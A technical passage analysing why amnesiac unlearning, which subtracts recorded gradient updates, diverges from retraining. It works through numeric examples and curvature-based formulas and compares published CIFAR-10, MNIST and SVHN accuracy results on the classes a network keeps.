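A compromise is to sort the data only partly. If the forgotten class makes up a share f of each batch that contains it, the share of affected batches is p/f. In CIFAR-10, filling half of each such batch with automobiles would reduce the affected share to 20%, and those batches would contain about 11% of the retained images. The owner would still have to choose the class in advance. Sorting every class this way would make any of them easier to remove, but then no batch would represent the whole dataset.

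## Why subtracting an update does not undo its effect

Suppose a model's owner sorts the training data so that every affected batch contains only the forgotten class. Subtracting the recorded updates then removes no training on retained examples, but it still doesn't give the weights that training without the class would have produced. Training computes each update from the current weights, so a batch of the forgotten class also changes every later update. Subtraction removes the batch's own update but not its effect on the later ones.

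### A worked example

In a simple example, a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and a learning rate of 0.5. The loss on a batch is half the squared distance between the weight and the batch's target, so each step moves the weight halfway to the target. Retained batches have a target of 2, and the forgotten batch has a target of 10. The model trains on a retained batch, then the forgotten batch, then another retained batch.

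| | Start | Retained batch | Forgotten batch | Retained batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in original training | 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.75 |
| Recorded update | – | +1 | +4.5 | −1.75 |
| Weight in retraining | 0 | 1 | skipped | 1.5 |

Subtracting the forgotten update of 4.5 from 3.75 gives −0.75, whereas retraining gives 1.5.

The mistake comes from the last step. In the original run, the weight was 5.5 before that step, so the retained batch lowered it by 1.75. In the retrained run, the weight is 1, and the same batch raises it by 0.5. Subtracting the recorded update leaves the 1.75 decrease in place, although that decrease corrected for a move the owner has cancelled. The last step had already halved the effect of the forgotten batch from 4.5 to 2.25, so the owner should have subtracted only 2.25.

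| Model | Weight | Loss on retained batches | Loss on the forgotten batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.75 | 1.53 | 19.5 |
| After subtraction | −0.75 | 3.78 | 57.8 |
| Retrained from scratch | 1.5 | 0.125 | 36.1 |

The retained loss more than doubles, although the owner did not subtract any updates from retained batches. The loss on the forgotten batch also rises well above the retrained model's, and someone who checked only that column might mistake this for thorough forgetting.

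*Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) calls the distance between the weights of the unlearned model and those of a model retrained from scratch the verification error. Here it is 2.25. The original weight of 3.75 is also 2.25 away from the retrained weight, so the subtraction moved the weight to the other side of the retrained value without reducing the verification error.

Measuring verification error requires the retrained model, which the owner hoped to avoid computing. The error can also be large even when the unlearned model behaves like the retrained one because, as Thudi and colleagues point out, rearranging a network's neurons changes its weights but not its outputs. A small error is more reliable evidence, since the two models' outputs converge as their weights do.

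The overshoot gets worse as training continues. The next table varies the number of retained steps after the forgotten batch.

| Later retained steps | Weight before subtraction | Weight after subtraction | Retrained weight | Retained loss after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.75 | 1.50 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 2.88 | −1.63 | 1.75 | 6.57 |
| 5 | 2.11 | −2.39 | 1.97 | 9.64 |
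| 10 | 2.00 | −2.50 | 2.00 | 10.11 |

Subtracting an update exactly undoes its effect only if the forgotten batch was the last one in training. After ten more training steps on retained data, the original model is almost identical to the retrained one, so the owner would do best to leave it unchanged. Subtracting the update would still move the weight by the full 4.5.

Repeated passes through the data add further errors. Suppose training alternates between a forgotten batch and a retained batch 100 times. The weight soon settles into a cycle, rising to about 7.3 after each forgotten batch and falling to about 4.7 after each retained one. It stays between 0 and 7.4 throughout training. But each logged update from the forgotten batch is about 2.7, and the 100 updates total about 270. Subtracting them all takes the weight to about −265, while retraining would take it to 2.

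This example exaggerates the conflict between classes, because one weight cannot fit both targets and the batches oppose each other forever. A large network can often fit both classes. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) note in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that the loss gradients vanish once a model fits its training data perfectly. The sum of the updates to be forgotten would then stop growing. Until then, part of each automobile update goes toward reversing the changes from the last few truck batches, and vice versa.

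### The surviving effect of an update

The same reasoning works for any number of weights, as long as the loss is quadratic, meaning its gradient changes at a constant rate as the weights move. Suppose a retrained run starts from the same weights as the original run and uses the retained batches in the same order. Let δ be the difference between the weights in the two runs.

At a forgotten batch, only the original run takes a step, so δ grows by the recorded update Δ. At a retained batch, both runs take a step, but from different weights. Their gradients differ by Hδ, where H is the curvature of the loss on that batch. The step therefore changes the difference from δ to

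$$\delta - \eta H \delta = (I - \eta H)\,\delta$$

where η is the learning rate and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. Every later retained step multiplies the difference again. By the end of training, the part of a forgotten update Δ_t that survives is

$$P_t\,\Delta_t, \qquad P_t = \prod_{\substack{s>t \\ s \notin A(F)}} (I - \eta H_s)$$

The product covers the retained steps after step t, with later steps on the left, and A(F) is the set of affected steps as before. The original weights differ from the retrained ones by the sum of these surviving effects. Subtraction removes the whole of each Δ_t instead, so its error is

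$$\theta' - \theta_{\text{retrained}} = -\sum_{t \in A(F)} (I - P_t)\,\Delta_t$$

and the verification error is the length of this list of numbers. In the worked example, H is 1 and there is one later step, so P is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Half of the 4.5 survives, and the other half is the error. (In mixed batches, subtraction also removes the training on retained examples, which adds an error of its own.)

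Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. For a network, it is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, and each entry gives how fast one weight's gradient changes as another weight moves. ResNet-18's matrix would have about 125 trillion entries, so researchers avoid building it. They instead compute its product with a given list of numbers directly, which takes about as long as computing a few gradients.

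A loss can curve steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 later steps, an update in a direction of curvature 1 keeps less than 0.003% of its effect, because 0.9^100 is about 0.00003. In a direction of curvature 0.01, it keeps about 90%. In a flat direction, it keeps its full effect, and subtracting the update removes exactly that. If the curvature is −0.01, so that the loss bends downwards, the effect grows to about 110% and subtraction removes too little.

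The overshoot harms the retained classes because it is largest in steep directions, where later retained batches had already undone the update, and smallest in flat ones. Moving a distance e from the minimum of a quadratic loss raises the loss by half the curvature times e², so an error of a given size raises the loss most in the steep directions.

The steep directions also tend to be ones that the classes share. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, approximate a batch's curvature by combining the gradients of its examples. Under this approximation, an update loses most of its effect where later examples have similar gradients. Their example is an early text about quantum computing, which has less influence on a language model if more texts on the subject follow. Similarly, later pictures of trucks could have taught a network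 much of what it first learned about wheels from automobiles, but subtracting the automobile updates still removes that knowledge.

### Deep networks

Because a deep network's loss isn't quadratic, its curvature changes as the weights move. The two runs therefore have different curvatures at each step, and the product is an approximation.

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, derived the product to find harmful training examples. They estimated how the final weights would change if one example were removed from its batch and the rest of the run stayed the same. If the example appeared in several epochs, they added up the estimates. They tested the method on datasets of 200 examples, small enough that they could repeat the training run without each example in turn. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*,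 derived the same product for unlearning and use it to correct for later updates.

Hara and colleagues also proved upper bounds on the estimate's error. For smooth, strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum and curve upwards in every direction, the bound shrinks as more steps follow. For other losses, it can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. It is also proportional to how fast the curvature can change, so it is zero for a quadratic loss. Real errors are usually much smaller than these worst-case bounds, but the bounds do not guarantee that the formula holds over thousands of steps in a network like ResNet-18.

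Whatever the product's exact size, several experiments with language models support its main implication, that later training weakens an update's effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted whole batches into the training of a model with about a billion weights. The loss on each inserted batch fell sharply, then gradually returned to the level of a model that had never seen the batch. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measured finished models' losses on their own training batches and found that the models did about as well on early batches as on text they had never seen.

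The effect of training on a batch doesn't always disappear completely with further training. In *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model whose training differed only in the batch at step 5,000. After another 5,000 steps, the copy that had trained on the batch still had a lower loss on it, by 0.016 or 0.030 depending on the optimiser. The losses were around 3, so the difference was about 1% of the loss or less.

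All of these experiments measured loss on the batch, not the distance between weights. Two models can have the same loss even if their weights differ a lot in flat directions. The experiments also used language models, which typically train on each text once, whereas image classifiers train on the same images many times.

How much of an update remains also depends on the learning rate. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) reports that models remember later batches better, and that the falling learning rate may be the main reason. This fits the formula, because most training schedules lower η towards the end, which brings I − ηH close to I and leaves late updates almost unchanged. Subtraction should therefore be fairly accurate for the last updates and much less accurate for those in the middle of training.

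Wang and colleagues estimated how much each batch influenced the final loss of a language model with 410 million weights. Influence was high very briefly at the start, low for most of training, and higher again towards the end. If later training only shrank the effect of every update, the first updates should matter least. Perhaps the loss curves downwards in important directions early on, so that small differences grow before they shrink. Whatever the explanation, subtracting exactly the recorded update would cancel its effect only by chance.

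### The expansion in Unrolling SGD

The surviving-effect formula starts from the recorded updates. Thudi and colleagues instead tried to express the final weights using only gradients at the starting weights. The second step of training uses a gradient at θ₁, which is unknown at the start. But it is roughly the gradient at θ₀ plus the curvature times the distance moved. Making this substitution at every step gives

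$$\theta_t \approx \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} g_i + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} f(i)$$

Here g_i is the gradient on batch i at the starting weights. The terms of the second sum build on each other:

$$f(i) = -\eta H_i \Big( -\eta \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} g_j + \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} f(j) \Big), \qquad f(0) = 0$$

The first sum treats every batch as if training had started with it, so the order of the batches doesn't affect the result. The second sum corrects for the changes earlier batches had already made to the weights, so it depends on which batches came first.

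In the worked example, the gradients at the starting weight are −2, −10 and −2, so the first sum contributes 0.5 × 14 = 7. The second sum contributes −0.5 for the forgotten batch and −2.75 for the last retained batch. The total, 3.75, exactly matches the weight that training produced because the loss is quadratic.

To remove a batch from the first sum, the owner only has to add back its gradient once for each time the batch appeared. Thudi and colleagues call this single gradient unlearning. In the example, it lowers the weight by 5, from 3.75 to −1.25, which is further from the correct 1.5 than the −0.75 that comes from subtracting the recorded update. The remaining error of 2.75 is the forgotten batch's share of the second sum.

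Removing that share would be expensive. Even among the largest terms, the unwanted data appears in t − 1 of them, and each takes at least as much computation as a gradient. With one example per batch, the total is about as much as training. Thudi and colleagues therefore leave the second sum alone and estimate its size. They keep only the terms with η², assume that the weights moved steadily from start to finish, and arrive at what they call the unlearning error:

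$$e = \eta^2 \cdot \frac{\lVert \theta_t - \theta_0 \rVert}{t} \cdot \sigma \cdot \frac{t^2 - t}{2}$$

Here ‖θ_t − θ₀‖ is the distance between the initial and final weights, and σ is the largest curvature on a batch, averaged over training. Cancelling a t shows that e is proportional to t − 1, to σ and to this distance. The value of e is zero if there was only one step or if the loss has no curvature, because the gradients then don't depend on earlier steps.

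The formula seems to contain an extra factor of the learning rate η, because the derivation replaces a sum of gradients with the distance moved, which is that sum multiplied by η. This doesn't affect comparisons between runs with the same learning rate.

In experiments, the estimate (unlearning error) tracked the real error (verification error) well. The two rose together as a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a correlation of 0.93. Verification error also depended on how far the weights moved from their starting values. Training a text classifier with a penalty that kept its weights closer to the start reduced verification error from 4.35 to 0.57 and barely changed accuracy.

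The derivation covers single gradient unlearning of one data point and uses gradients at the starting weights. In amnesiac unlearning, a recorded update comes from a gradient at the weights partway through training. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that their theoretical bounds don't apply to amnesiac unlearning. They still tested the method in 104 training set-ups, and the correlation between unlearning error and verification error was 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on CIFAR-100.

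These correlations are good evidence that longer training, steeper curvature and greater distance make subtraction less accurate, but they don't measure how many retained images a network would misclassify. The tests also covered small deletions rather than whole classes. To match their theory, Thudi and colleagues trained without momentum, data augmentation or a falling learning rate. Their ResNet-18 networks reached only about 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the code they adapted reaches 93% with those features on.

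### Large subtractions

Both formulas use Taylor expansions, which approximate a curved function by a straight line near one point. When the curvature changes at a limited rate, the error in the predicted gradient grows with the square of the distance, so a subtraction ten times as large can make the error a hundred times as large. Block and colleagues' unlearning method also uses a straight-line approximation, taken around the trained weights. They note that it is valid only while the weights change little, so they add a penalty to keep the change small.

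A single image is 0.002% of CIFAR-10's training data, while a whole class is 10%. *MAGIC* (2025) tested whether straight-line predictions of the effect of removing data stay accurate as more is removed. Its method computes exactly how a model's outputs would begin to change if some examples had slightly less weight in training, including the effect on all later steps. The predictions were almost perfect when 1% of the data was removed and less accurate at 20%. A whole class falls between the two, but removing it also skews the data more than removing a random sample of the same size.

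Unlike subtraction, that method takes later training into account, so its results are close to a best case. But *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which applies it to language models, reports that the method's predictions are valid only when the training recipe is smooth, meaning that a slight change in the data changes the final model only slightly.

When removing a class, the main problem is usually how far subtraction moves the weights. With ordinary shuffling, it returns them to their random starting values, where the network's behavior doesn't depend on the curvature near the trained weights. With sorted batches, the subtracted total can exceed the distance that training covered, as in the example that ended at −265, and the weights land in a region that training never visited. Neither formula predicts how the network will behave there.

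The error from one subtracted update may be too small to notice, but thousands of errors add up when they point in similar directions, as updates from the same class are likely to do. This fits the advice of Graves and colleagues to follow the subtraction with repair training when many batches are affected.

### Momentum, Adam and batch normalisation

The formulas so far assume plain stochastic gradient descent. Momentum spreads a batch's effect over later updates, so the recorded update contains only part of it. In the language-model experiment with inserted batches, the loss on a batch reached its lowest point about 25 steps after the model trained on it. *Train Once, Answer All* suggests momentum as the likely cause.

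Xu and colleagues tested this more directly with their own optimiser, which retains old gradients for much longer than usual. They trained on a chosen batch at step 5,000 and made three copies of the model at step 7,500. One copy kept the batch's old gradient in the optimiser's memory, one deleted it, and one replaced it with a new gradient for the same batch at the current weights. At step 10,000, the loss on the batch was 3.038 with the old gradient, 3.048 with it deleted and 3.025 with the new one. The old gradient still helped, but less than the new one. Gradients go out of date as the weights change, so every entry in an amnesiac log is out of date. With Muon, an existing optimiser with a shorter memory, the losses of the three copies differed by less than 0.002.

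Researchers disagree about how much momentum changes forgetting over a whole training run. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that a small network forgot more as momentum increased, and that forgetting rose and fell in waves. Bergsma and colleagues varied the momentum of their language models widely, even setting it to zero, and saw little difference in which batches the models remembered. The different optimisers may explain the different results. In ordinary momentum, a higher setting also makes the total step larger, while the optimiser Bergsma and colleagues used scales each new gradient down to compensate.

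That optimiser was AdamW, a version of Adam and the usual choice for language models. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It then divides the first by the square root of the second:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Here m̂ and v̂ are the two averages, corrected for the first few steps, λ sets the weight decay, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, an update is no longer proportional to the gradient. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) points out that removing an example from a batch is therefore not the same as subtracting a share of the update.

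For example, at the first step the averages contain only one gradient, so the division leaves just its sign, and the weight moves by about η whatever the gradient's size. If retained examples contribute 2 to the gradient and forgotten ones contribute 10, removing the forgotten ones would change the gradient from 12 to 2 and leave the step the same. If the forgotten ones contributed −10 instead, removing them would change the gradient from −8 to 2 and reverse the step.

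A large gradient from a forgotten batch also raises v̂, the running average of squared gradients, and so shrinks the updates from the retained batches that follow. With the common setting β₂ = 0.999, this lasts for roughly a thousand steps. Subtracting the forgotten batch's update does not restore those later updates to the size they would have had without it.

Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, extended the product formula to this case by replacing I − ηH with a larger matrix that acts on the weights and both averages together. A change in the averages first reaches the weights one step later, and its effect can grow for several steps before it fades, even when training is stable. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) likewise treats the weights and the two averages as a single state. Two runs with identical weights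 can go on to produce different models if their averages differ, and subtracting an update changes only the weights.

Leaving the optimiser's memory uncorrected matters mainly if training continues afterwards. In Stewart's simulations with online L-BFGS, correcting only the weights eventually gave some of the largest weight errors of the methods tested.

AdamW's weight decay also shrinks past updates, regardless of the curvature. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that factor is 0.9999, and 37% of an update is left after 10,000 steps. Bergsma and colleagues found that the timescale of this decay largely determined which batches their models retained under a given learning-rate schedule. The decay factors are known, so a model's owner could scale each old update by the right amount before subtracting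 it, but this would not correct for the curvature.

Batch normalisation normalises each example using the mean and variance of its batch, so an automobile image in a mixed batch changes the gradients for the truck images in that batch. Retraining without the automobile image would give different gradients for those trucks, even at the same weights.

Sorting the batches by class avoids this, but it can spoil the running averages. *PURGE* (*PURGE* (2026)), which introduces a different unlearning method, reports that test accuracy fell to 21.6% within a few hundred steps when early versions of the method ran single-class batches through a CIFAR-10 network. Those batches had overwritten the running averages, and freezing the averages fixed the problem at once. An owner who trains with sorted batches can't freeze them from the start, because the network needs averages that cover every class.

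## Measured accuracy on retained classes

Published measurements of retained accuracy after subtraction vary widely. For a ResNet-18 after unlearning one class of CIFAR-10, Gogineni and Nadimi report 13.64%, little better than guessing. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, report 76.31% for the same network and dataset, slightly higher than before unlearning. The studies may have subtracted updates from different amounts of training, and some may have trained their networks further before measuring accuracy.

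### Early measurements

Graves and colleagues tested subtraction with a ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-100, and present the results mainly as graphs. Accuracy on the retained classes fell slightly on MNIST, as mentioned earlier, and fell more on the other 99 classes of CIFAR-100, where they subtracted the updates from about 6% of the batches. A little further training restored the lost accuracy in both cases.

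Averaged over ten runs, accuracy over all classes stayed close to its original level when up to 1% of the batches were removed, then fell quickly. With 50,000 training images and batches of 128, removing just four images would affect about 1% of the batches, and removing 24 would affect about 6%. With batches of 16, it would take about 31 images to reach 1%.

Accuracy drops more steeply beyond 1% than the share of subtracted updates might suggest. Many updates partly cancel each other, so a small share of them can add up to a large change in the weights. If every update instead moved the weights a little further along the same path, subtracting 6% of them would leave the network 94% of the way from its starting weights to its trained ones, and it would probably still work well.

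Graves and colleagues say in their abstract that both methods remove data "while maintaining model efficacy", and in their introduction they promise "virtually no impact" on unrelated data. Their experiments support this for relabelling, but for subtraction only when few batches are affected or when repair training follows. They acknowledge this later in the paper, but someone who read only the abstract would expect much less damage than they measured.

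The damage depends on more than the share of affected batches. With about 6% of batches affected, Graves and colleagues describe a milder loss of accuracy than Becker and Liebig, whose retained accuracy fell to about chance after they removed a single image. Becker and Liebig trained for many epochs on a very small dataset, so later training had probably reversed much of the effect of the updates they subtracted.

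Zhang and colleagues measured much smaller losses in accuracy on personal records in the random-deletion experiments mentioned earlier. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three datasets: Adult (predicting income), Bank (predicting whether a customer takes out a deposit) and COMPAS (predicting whether a defendant reoffends). After the random deletions, retraining gave better accuracy than amnesiac unlearning on Adult and Bank. In a separate test, they deleted half the records of one group, such as men or women, and accuracy changed by less than 5%.

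These results are weak evidence about removing a class, because the deleted records carried both labels and the network still had to predict both. As on Bank, a model can also score fairly well on Adult without learning much, since always predicting the lower income is right about 76% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. It has the same weakness, since always predicting the positive label on Bank gives an F1 score of 0.99.

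### Class removal without repair training

Gogineni and Nadimi made the most extensive measurements of subtraction on whole classes. They trained twelve networks for eight epochs with batches of 128. The networks ranged from a two-layer perceptron (MLP) to vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and OrganAMNIST (CT images of eleven organs). They removed the digit 3 from MNIST and SVHN, cats from CIFAR-10 and one organ from OrganAMNIST.

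The table gives retained accuracy. Accuracy on the forgotten class was zero after retraining and subtraction, and at most 2.7% after relabelling.

| Dataset | Network | Retrained | Subtraction | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MLP | 97.85% | 59.58% | 92.19% |
| MNIST | LeNet | 97.80% | 65.89% | 87.66% |
| MNIST | ResNet-9 | 99.24% | 74.81% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 77.18% | 16.77% | 57.07% |
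| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 73.61% | 13.64% | 69.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Simple ViT | 65.77% | 21.66% | 66.20% |
| SVHN | VGG19 | 93.72% | 22.29% | 80.56% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 92.23% | 17.24% | 87.23% |
| SVHN | Simple ViT | 90.50% | 24.25% | 82.83% |
| OrganAMNIST | AlexNet | 87.71% | 40.73% | 75.53% |
| OrganAMNIST | ResNet-50 | 92.79% | 18.03% | 91.85% |
| OrganAMNIST | ViT-Large | 86.77% | 15.15% | 83.47% |

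Compared with retraining, subtraction lowered accuracy on the retained classes by 24 to 75 percentage points, and by 55 on average. Relabelling lowered it by 7 points on average, but by 20 for the VGG11 network. However, Gogineni and Nadimi tuned the settings for relabelling, while full subtraction had nothing comparable to tune.

Other methods also did better than subtraction on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Gradient ascent left retained accuracy at 66.47%. A method that trains the network on noise designed to raise the loss on the forgotten class left it at 67.42%, even without its usual repair step. But that method uses some retained data during unlearning, which subtraction doesn't need.

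On CIFAR-10, a network that gave every image the same retained label would score 11.1%, so the ResNet-18 had lost nearly all its ability to classify images. On SVHN, always answering "1" would score 22.0% once the threes are removed, because low digits are more common in house numbers. The VGG19 scored 22.29% on SVHN and the ResNet-18 only 17.24%.

Gogineni and Nadimi left out the repair training that Graves and colleagues recommend when many batches are affected. Their figures therefore measure the damage from subtraction alone, and an owner who also did the repair training could end up with a much better network. Their own variant, partial amnesiac unlearning, did much better than the original method, also without repair.

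Even without subtraction, the networks were not very accurate. After eight epochs, the retrained ResNet-18 correctly classified 73.61% of the retained CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.74% for the one Gao and colleagues retrained. Longer training would probably make subtraction worse, because more of the recorded updates would be out of date. The published table gives one figure per network, with no range over repeated runs. Small differences between networks may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between subtraction and retraining is much too large and consistent for that.

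### Uneven losses between classes

Gogineni and Nadimi also report accuracy on three randomly chosen retained classes in each dataset. For CIFAR-10, these are birds, horses and trucks. The last column below shows the average accuracy on the other six retained classes, calculated from the known number of test images in each class of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy on three retained classes | Other six |
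|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 2: 89.72%; 7: 0.38%; 9: 99.60% | 58% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 2: 54.36%; 7: 96.01%; 9: 98.81% | 57% |
| MNIST, ResNet-9 | 2: 3.58%; 7: 98.44%; 9: 0.09% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | Birds: 41.60%; horses: 6.50%; trucks: 2.90% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Birds: 1.20%; horses: 0%; trucks: 0% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, Simple ViT | Birds: 22.60%; horses: 0%; trucks: 0% | 29% |
| SVHN, VGG19 | 2: 0%; 5: 0%; 8: 0% | 34% |
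| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 2: 0%; 5: 48.40%; 8: 92.46% | 9% |
| SVHN, Simple ViT | 2: 20.36%; 5: 0%; 8: 0% | 32% |

Networks with the same average retained accuracy can make very different errors. The MNIST ResNet-9 had a retained accuracy of 74.81%, and almost all of the loss came from the digits 2 and 9, which make up 23% of the retained test images. The network misclassified nearly all of those images but classified the other seven digits about as well as an undamaged network.

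This pattern is further evidence that Gogineni and Nadimi subtracted much less than the whole of the ResNet-9's training.

The VGG11 network on CIFAR-10 is closer to the opposite extreme. It classified about 1,510 of the 9,000 retained test images correctly, and about 510 of those were birds, horses or trucks. The other 1,000 or so came from six classes with 1,000 images each. The network could have classified all of one class correctly and none of the other five, or about a sixth of each. The first result would occur if it gave almost every image the same label, which would make it useless despite scoring close to 100% on one class.

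The SVHN VGG19 appears to answer "1" almost every time. It recognised no twos, fives or eights, and its total score is almost exactly what it would get by always answering "1". On the organ scans, AlexNet recognised 99.93% of the images of one retained organ, but only 1.25% and 1.27% for two others.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) examines how averages can hide losses after unlearning in general. One experiment deletes half of the data in a hamster class and compares unlearned networks with retrained ones. It finds differences on the affected class that overall accuracy does not capture. The paper also groups images by their similarity to the deleted data to check whether the damage is concentrated near what was removed.

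In Gogineni and Nadimi's CIFAR-10 networks, subtraction also damaged classes that look little like the forgotten one. After cats were removed, all three networks recognised at most 3% of trucks. Relabelling caused more selective losses. After threes were relabelled, the VGG19 trained on SVHN still had 80.56% accuracy across the retained classes, but it recognised only 29.02% of fives. The digits 3 and 5 look alike, so training the network to misread threes may have disrupted its recognition of fives.

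Differences in accuracy between retained classes can matter more to a network's owner than the average. A network that reads most digits well but never recognises a 9 may be unusable for postcodes, even though its average accuracy is only moderately lower. Testing each retained class separately would reveal the problem and requires only a labelled test set.

### Affected batches and activation maps

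Gogineni and Nadimi plotted retained accuracy against the share of affected batches, from 2% to 10%. Accuracy fell as the share rose, which agrees with the earlier graph by Graves and colleagues. The plots start at 2%, so they cannot confirm that removing 1% is nearly harmless.

The plots' accuracy axes suggest that some networks were much more robust than others. For one MNIST network, the axis starts at 88%, so accuracy apparently stayed near or above that level even with 10% of batches affected. For some CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks, the axis extends down to 20% or lower.

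In the main comparison, no MNIST network kept more than 75% accuracy. The article doesn't give the share of batches subtracted, but it was probably between a tenth and nearly all of them. If the two experiments used the same training settings, the share must have been more than a tenth, at least for the MNIST network with the narrow scale. The results for individual digits rule out a share close to 100% for the ResNet-9.

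Gogineni and Nadimi used class activation maps to examine how subtraction causes the damage. Each map is a heatmap over an image, showing which regions contribute most to the score for a chosen class. The calculation weights the outputs of the last convolutional layer, which retain information about position in the image, by their importance for that class. Red areas contribute a lot and blue areas very little.

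Gogineni and Nadimi compared maps of how much each image region contributed when LeNet, a small convolutional network, classified sevens and eights. After subtraction, some regions that had been important for the correct digit no longer contributed much. They take this as an explanation for the poor accuracy on retained classes.

The maps are weak evidence for that explanation. LeNet still recognised 96.01% of the sevens after subtraction. Partial amnesiac unlearning changed the maps less, but recognition of sevens was slightly lower, at 95.81%. The maps can therefore change with almost no damage to recognition. The published maps also cover only a few images. They show that subtraction changed how the network responded to these images, but not that this change caused the errors on other digits.

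### Measurements that found no loss

Zheng and colleagues studied whether an attacker can work out which class a network has forgotten, and measured accuracy to check that each unlearning method had worked. They used LeNet on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet-18 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They removed either one class or three randomly selected classes. The table gives their results for amnesiac unlearning, and its last column gives their retrained networks' accuracy on the retained classes.

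| Dataset | Classes removed | Forgotten: before → after | Retained: before → after | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 98.97% → 0.06% | 98.89% → 99.03% | 99.06% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 86.82% → 0.00% | 88.61% → 89.88% | 91.42% |
| SVHN | 1 | 88.86% → 0.91% | 92.47% → 92.58% | 93.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 74.13% → 0.94% | 75.84% → 76.31% | 77.60% |
| MNIST | 3 | 97.22% → 0.00% | 99.02% → 99.24% | 99.30% |
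| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 74.02% → 0.00% | 91.26% → 92.95% | 92.44% |
| SVHN | 3 | 82.73% → 0.53% | 93.04% → 93.22% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 77.32% → 0.14% | 78.36% → 80.14% | 80.83% |

Accuracy on the retained classes rose in all eight cases, by between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points. Removing a class can cause a small rise, because a network that stops predicting "cat" but otherwise works as before will correctly classify some of the dogs it used to mistake for cats. Surprisingly, subtracting the updates apparently did not harm the retained classes.

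In the same tables, Zheng and colleagues' network still recognised 28.30% of the images of an MNIST digit after retraining without it, and 32.48% after retraining without three digits. Retraining from scratch should bring this figure to zero, as it did for Gao and colleagues. The article does not explain the results, but perhaps the retraining started from the old weights, or some of the removed data stayed in the training set. Although these figures concern retraining rather than subtraction, they make small differences in the tables harder to rely on.

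### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Zheng and colleagues cannot have obtained their results by subtracting every affected update from an ordinary training run. They removed three of ten classes, or about 30% of the data. With randomly mixed batches of 32, only about one batch in 90,000 would contain none of the three classes, so subtraction would leave an essentially untrained network, which could not recognise 80% of the retained CIFAR-10 images. They do not report the batch size, the number of epochs, how they formed the batches or whether they did any repair training.

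One possible explanation is that Zheng and colleagues used a different version of the method. They say amnesiac unlearning records "the update contribution of each sample", while Becker and Liebig define it using whole batches, as do Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh in the overview of their published code. If Zheng and colleagues recorded each image's contribution separately, they could have subtracted the forgotten images' contributions without removing any that came directly from retained images.

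Recording every contribution separately would take about 2,250 GB of storage per epoch for a ResNet-18 and 50,000 images. A running total would avoid this if the developer chose the classes to be removed before training. Either way, the developer would have to compute the gradients separately, which batch normalisation complicates. The wording may be a loose description of the usual method.

Even recording each image's update separately would not readily explain why the retained classes lost no accuracy, because the subtraction would still overshoot and shift those classes' scores unevenly. A CIFAR-10 network with 76% accuracy probably doesn't separate the retained classes well enough for such a shift to leave their accuracy unchanged.

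Sorting the data so that the forgotten classes have their own batches would have much the same effect as per-image recording, and the same objection applies. The starting accuracies are some indirect evidence of sorting. Before unlearning, the Fashion-MNIST network in the three-class test had an accuracy of only 74.02% on the classes to be forgotten, compared with 88% to 91% in the tests of the other methods. On SVHN, the accuracy was 82.73%, compared with about 92%.

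Random selection could explain only part of the gap. Some classes are harder than others, and shirts, for example, are difficult to tell apart from coats and pullovers. But choosing different classes to remove would not change the original network's overall accuracy, which also differs between the tests. Fashion-MNIST's ten classes are equally large, so the overall accuracy is the average of the two starting accuracies, weighted by three and seven. This is 86.1% for amnesiac unlearning and 89.8% for retraining, continued training and gradient ascent. Zheng and colleagues must therefore have started the amnesiac test from a different network.

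Using a different network makes sense because the developer has to record the updates during training. The network's weakness on the classes to be forgotten is harder to explain. If those classes had their own batches and the last batches of training contained other classes, the network would have partly forgotten them before the unlearning began. But this does not fit the three-class test on CIFAR-10, where the amnesiac network recognised the classes to be forgotten almost as well as the rest. Its overall starting accuracy in that test was 78.0%, compared with 75.0% for the three other methods.

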